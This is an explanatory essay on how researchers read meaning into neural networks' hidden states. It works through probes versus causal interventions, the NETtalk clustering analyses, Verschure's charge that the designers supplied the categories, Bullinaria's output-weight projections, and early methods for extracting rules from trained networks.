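# Reading the internal states of neural networks: who supplies the meaning

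## Why the internal states of a neural network come without labels

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through several stages of simple arithmetic. Such networks recognise faces, transcribe speech and, as language models, write text. Engineers choose how many stages a network has and how the stages connect, but nobody writes the rules that lead from a photograph to a name. Instead, an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers are right often enough. The resulting network works, but nobody has stated what its internal numbers mean. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies such systems from the inside, try to do this afterwards. They may report that one unit responds to cats, or that a pattern across a thousand units stands for the past tense. Because researchers supply these descriptions,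 it is often unclear how much of the meaning comes from the network and how much from them.

### Units, weights and layers

The smallest part of a network is the unit, which holds one number at a time. The units of the input layer take their numbers from outside, for instance from the brightness of each dot in a photograph. Every other unit computes its number from units in earlier layers. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, which belongs to that one connection, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed curve. For a unit j that receives the values yᵢ:

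xⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ yᵢ + bⱼ  and  yⱼ = f(xⱼ)

Earlier networks mostly used a smooth S-shaped curve for f. By 2015, the most popular choice was max(x, 0), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves other totals unchanged (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015). Suppose a unit receives 0.5 and 1 over connections with weights 4 and −1, and has a bias of 0.2. Its total is 2 − 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, which it passes on unchanged because it is positive. No unit does anything more than this, though a large network may have hundreds of millions of weights or more.

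The layers between a network's input and output are called hidden layers. For a given input, each unit in a layer has a value, and the list of these values is the layer's activation vector. Printing the activation vector of a six-unit layer gives six numbers without labels, such as (0.9, 0, 0.4, 2.1, 0, 0.3).

Training starts from small random weights, which produce useless outputs. The trainer supplies examples, each with the output that the network ought to give, and measures the total error

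E = ½ Σ_c Σⱼ (yⱼ,c − dⱼ,c)²

where c runs over the examples, j over the output units, y is the value that the unit produced and d the value that the trainer wanted. The procedure known as back-propagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, set out in a four-page letter to *Nature*, works out for every weight how fast E would rise if that weight grew a little. It then moves each weight a small step the other way, Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, and starts again. After enough rounds the error is small.

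### What training leaves open

In the error formula, the wanted value d exists only for output units. A hidden unit i has no d of its own. Back-propagation gives it instead the quantity

∂E/∂yᵢ = Σⱼ (∂E/∂xⱼ) wⱼᵢ

which adds up the error signals of the units that i feeds, each multiplied by the weight of the connection. The sign of the sum shows whether a slightly higher value of yᵢ would have raised or lowered the error on this example. Nothing in it specifies what the unit should respond to. Rumelhart and his co-authors define hidden units in just these terms, as units whose "actual or desired states are not specified by the task".

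If two hidden units in the same layer swap places, each keeping all its incoming and outgoing weights, the network's outputs and error stay the same. Training therefore cannot favour having a cat detector in position 3 over having it in position 5. Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that corresponding units in two separately trained copies of one model may have entirely different roles.

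The 1986 letter also contains an early and careful attempt to read hidden units. Rumelhart and colleagues drew up two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each, and expressed them as 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt ...". The network had one input unit for each of the 24 people, one for each of twelve relationships, and one output unit for each possible answer. After training on 100 of the facts, it also answered the remaining four correctly. The researchers then inspected the weights leading from the people to a group of six hidden units. One of these units mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of this was explicit in the input, because each person had a separate unit.

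The correct answers on the four unseen facts support this reading, because they suggest that the network had picked up the structure that the trees share. But during training the researchers shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each change, so that a weight stayed large only if it helped to reduce the error. They did this to make the weights easier to interpret, so that aim had already shaped the network they went on to interpret. The word "generation" also came from the researchers, who had drawn the trees and knew what a family is. They report no trial in which they forced the generation unit to another value and checked whether the answer moved up or down the tree.

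Output units have training targets, but those targets are also only numbers. Suppose a face recogniser has twenty output units and a photograph switches on unit 7. This means "this is Anna" only to someone who has the list that matches Anna's name to unit 7. If someone swaps Anna and Ben on the list after training, the network's weights and activations stay the same, but every answer about either of them is now wrong. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton print the scores a real image network gave a photograph of a white Samoyed dog: 16 for Samoyed, 5.7 for papillon, 2.7 for Pomeranian, and lower scores down to 0.4 for white wolf. The network computes the scores, but the names come from the people who labelled the training pictures. Those people made their list before training began, and training forced the outputs to agree with it. Hidden layers have no such list, so anyone who wants one has to compile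 it after training.

### Three questions about a reading

An external interpreter is a person who studies the weights, a statistical tool, or another model that assigns meanings to a network's internal states. A reading is the interpreter's claim that a certain internal state stands for a certain thing. We can ask three questions about any reading.

1. What did the interpreter put in?
2. Would the same reading have come from the data alone, or from an untrained network?
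3. Does the network itself use what the interpreter read?

Interpreters usually supply more than a name for an internal state. Belinkov (2021) observes in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of methods for studying language networks, that researchers have to pick a property before looking for it. They tend to choose properties for which labelled data already exist, often only in English, and properties they expect to matter, so those that nobody thought of go unnoticed.

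Analysing a network's internal states can give plausible results even when the network has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio took a network for recognising handwritten digits and left all its weights at their random starting values. A simple classifier that read the digit from the network's layers had an error of 2 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for one that used the raw picture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish, lists several families of methods that yield plausible readings of random networks. Researchers therefore need a baseline, which they can get by running the same analysis on a network that has not been trained.

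Belinkov notes that early researchers tended to assume that if a property could be read from a hidden layer, the network relied on it.

### A probe, an intervention and four photographs

The most common instrument for such readings is the probe, a small classifier that the interpreter trains to predict a chosen property from a network's activation vectors. In the form that Alain and Bengio gave it, it computes

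predicted label = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the activation vector, W is a table of weights with one row for each possible label, and b is a list of constants. Each row gives one label a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b and leaves the network unchanged, which is why Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers. Unlike a thermometer, however, a probe learns what to measure from labelled examples.

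An intervention deliberately changes an internal state and lets the network continue computing from there. If the reading is right, the output should change as the reading predicts.

A toy network shows how far the results of the two can diverge. Its hidden layer has two units, h = (s, l). The identity cue s is 1 for Anna and 0 for Ben, and the lighting value l is 1 for bright and 0 for dark. The output is y = 3s + 0l, where 3 means Anna and 0 means Ben according to the list of names.

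| Photograph | s | l | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, bright | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Anna, dark | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Ben, bright | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben, dark | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An interpreter trains a probe for lighting. One solution gives "bright" the score 10l − 5 and "dark" the score −10l + 5. For a bright photograph the scores are 5 and −5, and softmax gives "bright" a probability of 0.99995. For a dark photograph, "dark" gets the same probability. The probe is right on all four pictures. The interpreter then changes the internal state for Anna in bright light, h = (1, 1). Setting l to 0 or to 50 leaves y at 3, but setting s to 0 instead reduces y to 0 and changes the answer to Ben. The lighting is perfectly decodable, meaning that an outside procedure can recover it, but it has no effect on the network's output.

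The example also shows how an intervention can mislead. Suppose the interpreter had only the pictures of Anna in bright light and Ben in the dark. Then s and l always agree, and a probe that weights them equally is as accurate as one that uses l alone. If the interpreter shifts h along the first probe's direction, s changes along with l. The output then changes, so lighting seems to affect it.

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a paper on recognising the intentions of drones, states as a proposition that in some networks a readout can recover a property M from an internal state, even though imposing a different value on M doesn't change the output probabilities. The paper also distinguishes decodability from the mere presence of information. A state that stores only the square of a number contains a good deal of information about that number, but no readout can recover its sign from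 that state.

A state can also affect one output of a network and not another. If the toy network had a second output z = 2l, l would determine z but still have no effect on the first output. *The Objective Decides* (2026) reports this situation in networks that predict how a physical system will develop. In the experiment, a conserved quantity could be read along a direction in a hidden layer. The value along that direction was replaced with the value from a different input, and the network was run one step further. In some cases the predicted next state didn't change, although the same direction had a clear effect on a readout that concerned the conserved quantity.

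Trained networks behave like the toy often enough for the problem to matter in practice. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Much of the tense information seems to have come from word vectors, lists of numbers for each word produced by earlier training on other text. In networks that started from random word vectors, probes recovered the tense only 60 to 63 per cent of the time.

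In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to continue strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), a task whose structure is fully known. Depth is the number of brackets still open, here 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 from left to right. Probes could estimate depth from the hidden states, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on those versions. They then blocked only the link through which a closing bracket draws on its matching opening bracket. On bracket pairs at least ten positions apart, accuracy fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random link. These results do not quite show that the networks make no use of depth, because further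 tests found that the depth and distance directions take part in computing where that link points.

A full-sized language model gives a similar result. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) examines sequences from a process with hidden states, where a good predictor has to keep estimating the process's current state. A probe recovered the ideal estimate well from OLMo-2-1B, although the model handles the task rather poorly. Interventions on the estimate failed, even when they replaced the whole activation vector.

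So a successful probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. An intervention helps to show this, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) warns against expecting too much of it. After researchers disable part of a language model, later parts can partly make up for the loss, and the measured effect then understates what the missing part normally does. Brains can also compensate for damage. When experimenters briefly silence a song region in a zebra finch, singing breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the region the bird recovers from the deficit. Even a clear effect establishes only that a component matters. To find out what the component contributes, researchers need interventions for which rival accounts predict different outcomes.

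### Carried, usable and used

Information can be present in a system's internal state without being used. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish four properties. A state carries information about something if the state depends on it statistically. The information is useful if it bears on the system's goals. For a rat looking for food in a maze, the layout is useful and the texture of the walls normally is not, although texture becomes useful if the rat wants to climb out. Information is in a usable format if some later stage could extract it. The signals that leave the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but in a tangled form that needs much further processing. Similarly, the contents of an encrypted file are usable only by someone with the key. Finally, a state is used if it has a causal effect on later processing.

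In the toy network, l carries information about the lighting in a very convenient format, but the information is useless for telling Anna from Ben, and the network does not use it. The cue s meets all four criteria. If Anna wore glasses and Ben did not, a third unit that recorded whether the person wears glasses, but had an outgoing weight of zero, would carry useful and usable information that the network does not use.

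Baker and colleagues derive three levels at which researchers speak of representation from these aspects. At Level 1, any state that carries information counts, so l represents the lighting, much as a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Level 2 requires information that could serve the system's goals, in a format the system could exploit. A linear probe is a typical Level 2 tool, and whether l qualifies depends on what one takes the network's task to be. Level 3 includes only states that affect later processing or behaviour, so only s qualifies. Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, since each suits a different kind of research. A Level 1 claim is legitimate as long as nobody mistakes it for a Level 3 claim. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference, some researchers placed their thinking at a higher level than their published work, and none placed it lower.

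Each level has a limitation. Level 1 can't treat a response as a mistake. If a state responds equally to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces, it represents "face or socket" until someone adds that the system's job is to find people. At Level 2, the conclusion depends on the researcher's assumptions about goals and about what the system could decode. Level 3 requires causal evidence, which is hard to get, and even good causal evidence may not settle what a state is about. If Anna wears the same red scarf in every photograph, s might stand for Anna or for the scarf, and setting s to 0 has the same effect either way. Philosophers disagree about what would decide between the two.

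Use also implies a user, which Baker and colleagues define minimally as the process that takes the state as input and performs the task in question. The user may be the next layer or the whole system, but it may also be a third party. For example, electrical recordings from someone's scalp can serve as a login signature, whatever the underlying activity does in the brain. With the lighting probe, too, only the experimenter, not the network, has a use for l. Most neuroscientists who decode brain activity hope to find information that the brain itself uses, so they often restrict themselves to decoders that the brain could implement.

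## NETtalk, the network that learned to read aloud

The family-tree network had six hidden units, few enough for its builders to inspect one at a time. NETtalk, described in Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, had eighty. It turned written English into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech. Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed its hidden layer statistically and found that it separated vowels from consonants. Admirers of such networks took this as a sign that a linguistic category could emerge from training alone. Verschure (1992), in *Taking Connectionism Seriously*, objected that the builders had put the category in themselves. Readers can check much of this dispute, because Sejnowski and Rosenberg printed the code on which they trained the network.

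### Seven letters in, one phoneme out

English spelling rules have many exceptions. The "a" is long in "brave" and "gave" but not in "have". Commercial systems of the time, such as DECtalk, kept common and irregular words in a look-up table of about a million bits and applied rules to the rest. NETtalk had neither a table nor rules. It received a window of seven letters and had to give the phoneme for the middle one, with the three letters on each side as context. The text then moved through the window by one letter.

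Each of the seven positions in the window had 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, and only one of the 29 was on at a time. The resulting 7 × 29 = 203 input units fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units. There were 203 × 80 + 80 × 26 = 18,320 connections, and adding one adjustable threshold for each of the 309 units gives the 18,629 weights that Sejnowski and Rosenberg report.

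Of the 26 output units, 21 stood for articulatory features, which describe how a speaker makes a sound, such as where in the mouth it is made, whether the vocal cords vibrate, whether the air stops completely and how high the tongue is. Each phoneme was coded as a combination of these features. The b of "bet", for instance, had the code "voiced, labial, stop". The other five units encoded stress and syllable boundaries. Since the output values rarely matched any code exactly, a program chose the phoneme whose code vector made the smallest angle with the output vector. DECtalk's speech synthesiser then played the chosen phonemes and stresses, bypassing the part of DECtalk that converts letters to phonemes.

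People defined NETtalk's inputs and outputs. They chose the alphabet for the input units and the articulatory features for the output units, and they drew up the list that turned output numbers into phonemes. Before training, they also lined up letters with sounds, inserting a special symbol wherever a letter was silent, so that "phone" became f, silent, o, n, silent. Training had to find weights that turned the 203 input numbers into 26 output numbers.

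Sejnowski and Rosenberg first trained the network on 1,024 words of transcribed speech from a child in first grade. After 50 passes it gave the right phoneme for 95 per cent of the letters, and on the next 439 words from the same child it reached 78 per cent. Verschure repeats these figures as percentages of words, which makes the network sound much better than it was. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, gives both measures for a later version, which got 90 per cent of the phonemes right on new words but only 49 per cent of the whole words. These figures are consistent, because if each letter has a 90 per cent chance of being right, a seven-letter word comes out entirely right about 48 per cent of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

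A second round of training used the thousand most common words in a pocket dictionary. A version with no hidden layer, whose input units connected directly to the output units, got 82 per cent of phonemes right, compared with 98 per cent for a version with 120 hidden units. Much of the mapping from letters to sounds therefore needs no hidden layer.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg also argue that the hidden layer cannot simply have memorised the dictionary. They found that each weight could change by about 0.25 before performance suffered, so four bits are enough to specify a weight, and the whole network holds about 80,000 bits. Storing the dictionary's 20,012 words would take nearly two million bits. The argument is weaker for the network whose hidden layer they later analysed, because they had trained it on only a thousand words. At the same rate, those would take about 100,000 bits, which is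 not far above the network's capacity. The 120-unit version is better evidence that such networks learn regularities, because it scored 77 per cent on the full dictionary after training on only the thousand words.

### From hidden activity to a tree

The analysed network had 80 hidden units and got 95 per cent of the phonemes right on the thousand dictionary words. Sejnowski and Rosenberg first drew its hidden layer for each letter of each word, showing each unit as a white square that was larger when the unit was more active. About a fifth of the units were highly active for any one input. One unit responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity, so examining them one by one explained little.

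The next step was averaging. The drawings suggested that the hidden layer was organised by letter-to-sound correspondences, such as "c sounded as k" or "c sounded as s". To test this, Sejnowski and Rosenberg took every occurrence of a correspondence p in the training words and averaged the activation vectors:

v_p = (1/n_p) Σ h(x)

Here h(x) is the activation vector for one window x, and the sum runs over the n_p windows in which the middle letter has that correspondence. This gave 79 vectors of 80 numbers each. The interpreter chooses what to average, and later steps cannot recover the differences between words that share a correspondence.

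The last step was hierarchical clustering. It starts with every vector in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups until one is left. The order of the joins forms a tree. A small invented example with two hidden units shows how it works.

| Correspondence | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| e as in "Pete" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| i as in "bit" | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| t as in "test" | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| d as in "deb" | 0.1 | 0.9 |

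The distance between two vectors is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, √Σ(uₖ − vₖ)². The two vowels, 0.1 apart, join first, followed by the two consonants, 0.2 apart. The interpreter needs another rule to compare groups with more than one member. Sejnowski and Rosenberg used complete linkage, which takes the distance between the two members, one from each group, that are farthest apart. Here those are "Pete" and "deb", so the two groups join at a distance of √(0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.13.

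The large gap between 0.2 and 1.13 makes the two branches convincing. The procedure returns a tree for any numbers, even random ones, and doesn't name the branches. The reader names them "vowels" and "consonants", which is easy because the reader knows which letters are at the bottom of each branch.

The first division in NETtalk's tree separated vowels from consonants completely. Vowels were then grouped by letter, so that different sounds of "a" lay together, while consonants followed a mixed pattern that depended more on how similar they sounded. Sejnowski and Rosenberg then trained three networks from different random starting weights. The final weights were completely different, and the researchers could not find units with the same function in different networks, but the three trees agreed except in some details. They concluded that one should look for a network's stable properties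 in groups of units rather than in single units, and suggested that the same may be true of neurons in the brain.

### Verschure's charge of circularity

Verschure describes the analysis as circular. The designers describe the task in their own terms, here letters and articulatory features, and encode these as patterns of numbers for the input and output layers. The network learns to keep different patterns apart and to treat similar ones alike, so its hidden layer reflects the differences and similarities that the designers put in. The designers then recognise their own distinctions in the hidden layer and report that the network discovered them.

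The argument draws on what William Clancey called the frame-of-reference problem. A system's designer, its observers and the system itself have different points of view, and people easily mistake the designer's or an observer's descriptions for the system's own. Verschure's *Connectionist explanation* illustrates this with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning. An engineer watches the specialist at work, divides the field into kinds of objects and events, and builds the program out of these categories. The program cannot revise them when the world changes. They rest on the engineer's experience, so someone who later finds them in the program learns how the engineer thinks.

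A robot controller that Verschure helped to build shows how observers can read meaning into a system's behaviour. It had two reflexes, turning away from collisions and turning towards targets, and it gradually learned to link range finder readings to them. In surroundings where targets lay behind holes in the walls, the robot began to follow walls. Anyone watching would say that it had a strategy involving walls, but the controller only produced momentary reactions of approach and avoidance, and none of its internal states represented a wall. With NETtalk, by contrast, Verschure accepts that the hidden layer separates vowels from consonants, and denies only that the network is responsible for that separation.

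To support the charge, Verschure sorted the published phoneme codes into vowels and consonants and counted the features. Only 8 of the 24 feature labels occurred in both classes, and most of those were rare in one of them. "Unvoiced", for example, occurred in twelve consonants and one vowel. But the 24 labels describe only 17 output units. According to Sejnowski and Rosenberg's appendix, six of these units represent positions in the mouth and serve both classes, each with one label for consonants and another for vowels. For example, "labial" (made with the lips) for a consonant and "front 1" for a vowel are the same unit. "Unvoiced" has no unit of its own and only means that the unit for voicing is off.

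The charge still holds after this correction. Three units encode tongue height, and every vowel code switches on at least one of them, while no consonant code does. The only apparent exception in Verschure's count is a sound in "logic", which Verschure takes to be the c. Its code, "high, front 1, front 2", is a vowel code, so the sound must be the i. Anyone with the list of codes could separate the vowels from the consonants perfectly by checking whether a height unit is on.

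Clustering, however, adds up differences over all units rather than relying on the most informative one, so shared positions can outweigh a difference in height. Six sounds from the appendix show this.

| Sound | Feature units switched on |
|---|---|
| e in "Pete" | high, tensed, front 1 |
| i in "bit" | high, front 1 |
| a in "bake" | medium, tensed, front 2 |
| b in "bet" | voiced, front 1 (labial), stop |
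| p in "pet" | front 1 (labial), stop |
| m in "met" | voiced, front 1 (labial), nasal |

Suppose the distance between two sounds is the number of units in which they differ. The vowels of "Pete" and "bit" differ in one unit and join, as do b and p. Then m joins b and p at a distance of 3. Under complete linkage, the two joined vowels are 4 units from the three consonants but 5 from the vowel of "bake", so they join the consonants. If "labial" and "front 1" were separate units, as Verschure's count treats them, the distance to the consonants would be 6 and the three vowels would join first.

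The units for stress restore the division between vowels and consonants. Sejnowski and Rosenberg assigned stress marks to vowels and syllable marks to the other letters. A vowel with primary stress switches on two stress units, while a consonant before it switches on one syllable unit instead. This adds 3 to every distance between a vowel and a consonant in the table and nothing to the distances within each class. The pair of vowels then lies 7 units from the consonants and still 5 from "bake". So the complete output code does contain the division, partly in units where Verschure did not look for it. Six sounds are too few to show how all 79 correspondences would cluster. A proper baseline would cluster the output codes themselves and compare that tree with the one from the hidden layer, but neither side reports having done this. Verschure does remark that analysing the codes directly would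 have been more efficient than making a network learn them first.

The same point explains why three networks gave the same tree. They started from different weights but had identical training targets, and Verschure argues that these targets forced them into the same grouping. Their agreement shows that the tree doesn't depend on one particular set of starting weights, but it can't show whether the tree comes from the network, the output code or the English language, because all three runs shared these.

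One of Verschure's objections probably rests on a misprint. Verschure objects to Sejnowski and Rosenberg's statement that NETtalk began "without considerable 'innate' knowledge" in the form of input and output representations chosen by the experimenters. The sentence continues "but with no knowledge specific for English", which makes sense as a contrast only if "without" should read "with". In that case, they had conceded that they built knowledge into the representations, and claimed only that none of it was specific to English.

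The grouping within each class fits the charge less well. If the output code had determined the whole tree, vowels should have grouped by tongue height or position, because those are the features in their codes. They grouped by letter instead, and the output code contains no letters. This grouping must come from the input side, where each letter has its own unit and nothing marks some letters as vowels. But it is not good evidence of learning either. All correspondences of "a" have the same middle letter, which sends the same signal into the hidden layer for each of them, with or without training. An untrained network would therefore tend to group them too. It might also separate some vowels from consonants, since the neighbours of a vowel letter in English text are mostly consonants, and that difference would show up in averages over many windows. Sejnowski and Rosenberg do not report a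 cluster analysis of an untrained network.

Verschure also discusses a network by Gorman and Sejnowski that told sonar echoes of metal cylinders from echoes of rocks. With 24 hidden units it was 99.8 per cent accurate. The builders hoped to label the hidden units, as they had hoped to label NETtalk's, but found that a single unit could encode several features and even several strategies at once. Verschure's explanation is that the input was an analogue sound spectrum that nobody had divided into symbols, so there were none to find in the hidden units. This is plausible, but it shifts the argument, because people had also chosen a code for the sonar network's output, with one unit for cylinders and one for rocks, and that was not enough to make the hidden layer readable.

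### The same task with another output code

The most direct test of the charge is to remove the articulatory features and see whether the vowels still separate. Rosenberg had done this in 1987. At the suggestion of the computer scientist Jerome Feldman, he gave the new network 55 output units, one for each phoneme or other symbol. In this code any two phonemes differ in exactly two units, so b is as far from p as it is from any vowel, and nothing in the output marks a vowel as a vowel.

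| | Sejnowski and Rosenberg | Rosenberg |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 80 | 80 |
| Output code | 26 units, features shared between phonemes | 55 units, one for each phoneme or symbol |
| Training words | 1,000 most common | about 16,000 from the dictionary |
| Words behind the averages | the training words | 1,000 new words |
| What the averages stand for | 79 letter-to-sound correspondences | 48 phonemes, all spellings pooled |
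| Distance | Euclidean | 1 minus the correlation |
| First division | vowels and consonants | vowels and consonants, with two exceptions |
| Vowels group next by | letter | position and height of the tongue |
| Consonants group next by | mostly sound | mostly letter |

The main division appeared again in a network without the designers' feature code, so this result does not need Verschure's explanation that the code forced the division on the hidden layer. The code may still have contributed to the division in the first network.

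The change of code seems to affect how the consonants group. They grouped largely by sound when the output included articulatory features, and by letter when it did not. Without the features, the sounds that "t" can stand for, including those in "thin", "this" and "chin", lay together, and so did the two sounds of "x". This fits the idea that the feature code produced the grouping by sound, and it supports Verschure on a point that neither of Verschure's two texts raises. However, the two studies also differ in their training words, their averages and their measure of distance, so the change in grouping can't be confidently attributed to the code alone.

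The vowels divided into front vowels, such as those of "Pete" and "bet", and back vowels, such as those of "lute" and "boat", and then by the height of the tongue. Rosenberg checked this with factor analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few weighted combinations. Three such combinations accounted for 68 per cent of the variation among ten vowels. Rosenberg could use them to predict the textbook values for tongue position and tongue height, both with a correlation of 0.96. The network seemed to have learned a model of the human mouth without being given a description of one in training.

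Rosenberg then looked for the same pattern in the dictionary, without any network, by counting how often each letter spells each of the ten vowels. The vowel of "book" is spelled half the time with "o" and half with "u". The vowel of "lute" is spelled with "o" 46 per cent of the time and with "u" 51 per cent, so the two vowels are spelled similarly, and they are also formed similarly in the mouth. The vowel of "bat" is spelled with "a" 99.9 per cent of the time. The same factor analysis, applied to these percentages, predicted tongue position with a correlation of 0.95, almost as well as the hidden layer had, but height with a correlation of only 0.79.

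So most of what looked like a model of the mouth was already present in English spelling. Averaging probably helped reveal it. Rosenberg pooled all spellings of a phoneme, so the average for each vowel mixes the patterns of several letters in proportion to how often English uses them. Two vowels with similar spellings then get similar averages, even if the hidden layer responds to little more than the middle letter. Elman's network for predicting the next word again raises the question of how far a tree of averages reflects the statistics of a text.

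Height might be an exception, since the hidden layer predicted it better than the spelling counts did. Rosenberg suggests that predicting height takes information from several letters at once, which the network had and the counts did not. But with only ten vowels, the correlations are unreliable. Three random predictors would explain on average a third of the variation among ten values, which corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.6. With four, the number Rosenberg needed for the spelling counts, the figure is about 0.67. The spelling counts' 0.79 is therefore not much better than chance, and the gap between it and the hidden layer's 0.96 is too uncertain to be strong evidence of an exception.

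Rosenberg also examined the network's mistakes. It seldom took a vowel for a consonant, and it tended to confuse vowels that are pronounced close together in the mouth, so the errors followed roughly the same pattern as the hidden layer. This goes a step beyond clustering because it connects the interpretation of the hidden layer to the network's output. But it is still a correlation, and similar spellings alone could produce both patterns. Nobody moved the hidden layer from a typical vowel state to a typical consonant state to see whether the output changed to match. When Sejnowski and Rosenberg damaged their network, they changed all its weights at random, which tests how robust the network is but not what any part of it represents.

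### Where clustering goes wrong

A tree can also misrepresent a network that performs well. Bullinaria's *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud* analysed a relative of NETtalk with a window of 13 letters, 300 hidden units and, like Rosenberg's network, one output unit for each phoneme. Because a letter such as "x" can stand for two sounds, the output layer had two sets of these units. The network learned to align letters with sounds during training, so nobody had to align them by hand. It learned all 2,998 one-syllable words in its training set, including the irregular ones, and pronounced 98.8 per cent of 166 invented words acceptably.

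The tree of averages again put most vowels together and most consonants together, with a third group for silent letters. But it put the vowels of some words in the wrong group. The "i" of "give" was among the long vowels, next to "gibe", and the "i" of "pint" was among the short ones, next to "tint". The network pronounced all four words correctly. The tree reflected the rule that a final "e" lengthens the vowel before it, but not the exceptions that the network had also learned.

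The reason is that the network does not use Euclidean distance. The output weights determine which differences between hidden states affect the output, so two states can be close together and produce different outputs, while two others can be far apart and produce the same one. The distances also vary little in a layer with 300 units. Those between the averages had a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, which leaves little variation for a clustering procedure to use.

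Bullinaria, in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, also tried discriminant analysis. Like a simple probe, this method searches for the direction in the hidden layer that best separates two groups chosen by the interpreter, here the long "i" of "pint" and the short "i" of "hit". With 160 examples the separation was essentially perfect, but it was equally good when Bullinaria assigned the examples to the two groups at random. With 300 hidden units and only 160 examples, a suitable direction exists for almost any grouping. Even with 14,766 words and invented words, a procedure that repeatedly adjusted the direction could separate random groups. It failed only in a smaller network with 30 hidden units, close to the minimum for the task.

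Bullinaria's preferred alternative takes the directions from the network itself. For a phoneme j with output weights wᵢⱼ and threshold θⱼ, the output-weight projection of a hidden state h is

zⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ hᵢ − θⱼ

This is the output unit's total before it passes through the S-shaped curve. A positive value means the network is giving phoneme j, and a value near zero marks a borderline case. On a graph with one axis for the long "i" and one for the short "i", all the words fell on the correct side. Irregular words such as "pint" lay near the border, as did "wind", which has two pronunciations. In the 300-unit network, the direction found by discriminant analysis was 113 degrees from the one the output weights use, so the two were closer to perpendicular than to aligned. In the 30-unit network, the angle was 24 degrees. An interpreter who relied on the discriminant direction would have described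 a distinction that is present in the hidden layer but that the network makes in another way.

The projections also led to a prediction about which words a damaged network would mispronounce first. Shrinking all the weights in the same proportion moves the hidden states towards a common point, so the words nearest to a border should cross it first. These were mostly rare irregular words, and the damaged network's first errors were indeed to pronounce such words as if they were regular. People with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, make the same kind of error.

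The method is simple only when a single hidden layer feeds one output unit for each phoneme. In the original NETtalk, the projections would run along features such as "voiced" and "high", and their names would again come from the designers' feature list. The projections also show only how the last set of weights uses the hidden state, not how the network produced it.

Contribution analysis, which Dennis Sanger introduced in 1989, examines individual hidden units. The contribution of hidden unit i to output j is the product wᵢⱼhᵢ, with its sign reversed if the output's total is negative, so that a positive contribution always supports the network's answer. Suppose three hidden units have the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, their weights to one output are 2, 0 and −5, and the threshold is 0.5. The contributions are 1.8, 0 and −0.5, and subtracting the threshold from their sum gives a total of 0.8.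 The second unit is almost as active as the first and would count almost as much in a clustering, but it contributes nothing to this output. Removing the first unit would change the total to −1 and reverse the answer.

Bullinaria measures how much a network depends on single units by the ratio of each contribution to the total. If a ratio is above 1, losing that contribution changes the answer. In a simple test model, the share of inputs with at least one such contribution fell from 100 per cent in the smallest networks that could do the task to zero in networks with more than 150 hidden units. An interpreter who removes units one at a time from those larger networks may therefore see no effect anywhere.

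### Rules extracted from trained networks

Trees, projections and contributions are numbers or pictures, but in the 1990s several researchers wanted statements that a person could read and check. Rule extraction methods derive such statements, in the form of rules, from a trained network. For NETtalk, one rule might be that the letter "c" is pronounced s before "e", "i" or "y", and k otherwise.

In 1993, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik published an influential method for turning a trained network back into rules. They began with rules that biologists had written for recognising certain sites in DNA, and built a network in which each unit stood for a term in those rules. They then trained the network on examples, which adjusted its weights. To extract the new rules, they sorted the weights entering each unit into groups of similar size, replaced each weight with its group's average, and dropped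 any group that could never change whether the unit turned on. Suppose a unit has incoming weights of 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 0.1 and a bias of −3, and turns on when its total is above zero. The first three weights become 2. Two of them are enough to overcome the bias and one is not, whatever the fourth input is. The fourth condition is therefore dropped, and the rule becomes "at least two of the other three conditions".

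The extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the networks they came from. Their wording depended on Towell and Shavlik's explicit assumption that training does not greatly change what a unit stands for, so each unit kept its name from the biologists' rules. If training had greatly changed what a unit stood for, the extracted rule could still give good answers under a misleading name, which is another instance of the frame-of-reference problem.

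In 1996, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik used a different method, called Trepan. It builds a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the input, from the network's answers to real cases and, where those run out, to invented ones. Craven and Shavlik judged the tree partly by its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the network. Because Trepan never examines the hidden units, it works for any kind of network but cannot show what those units do.

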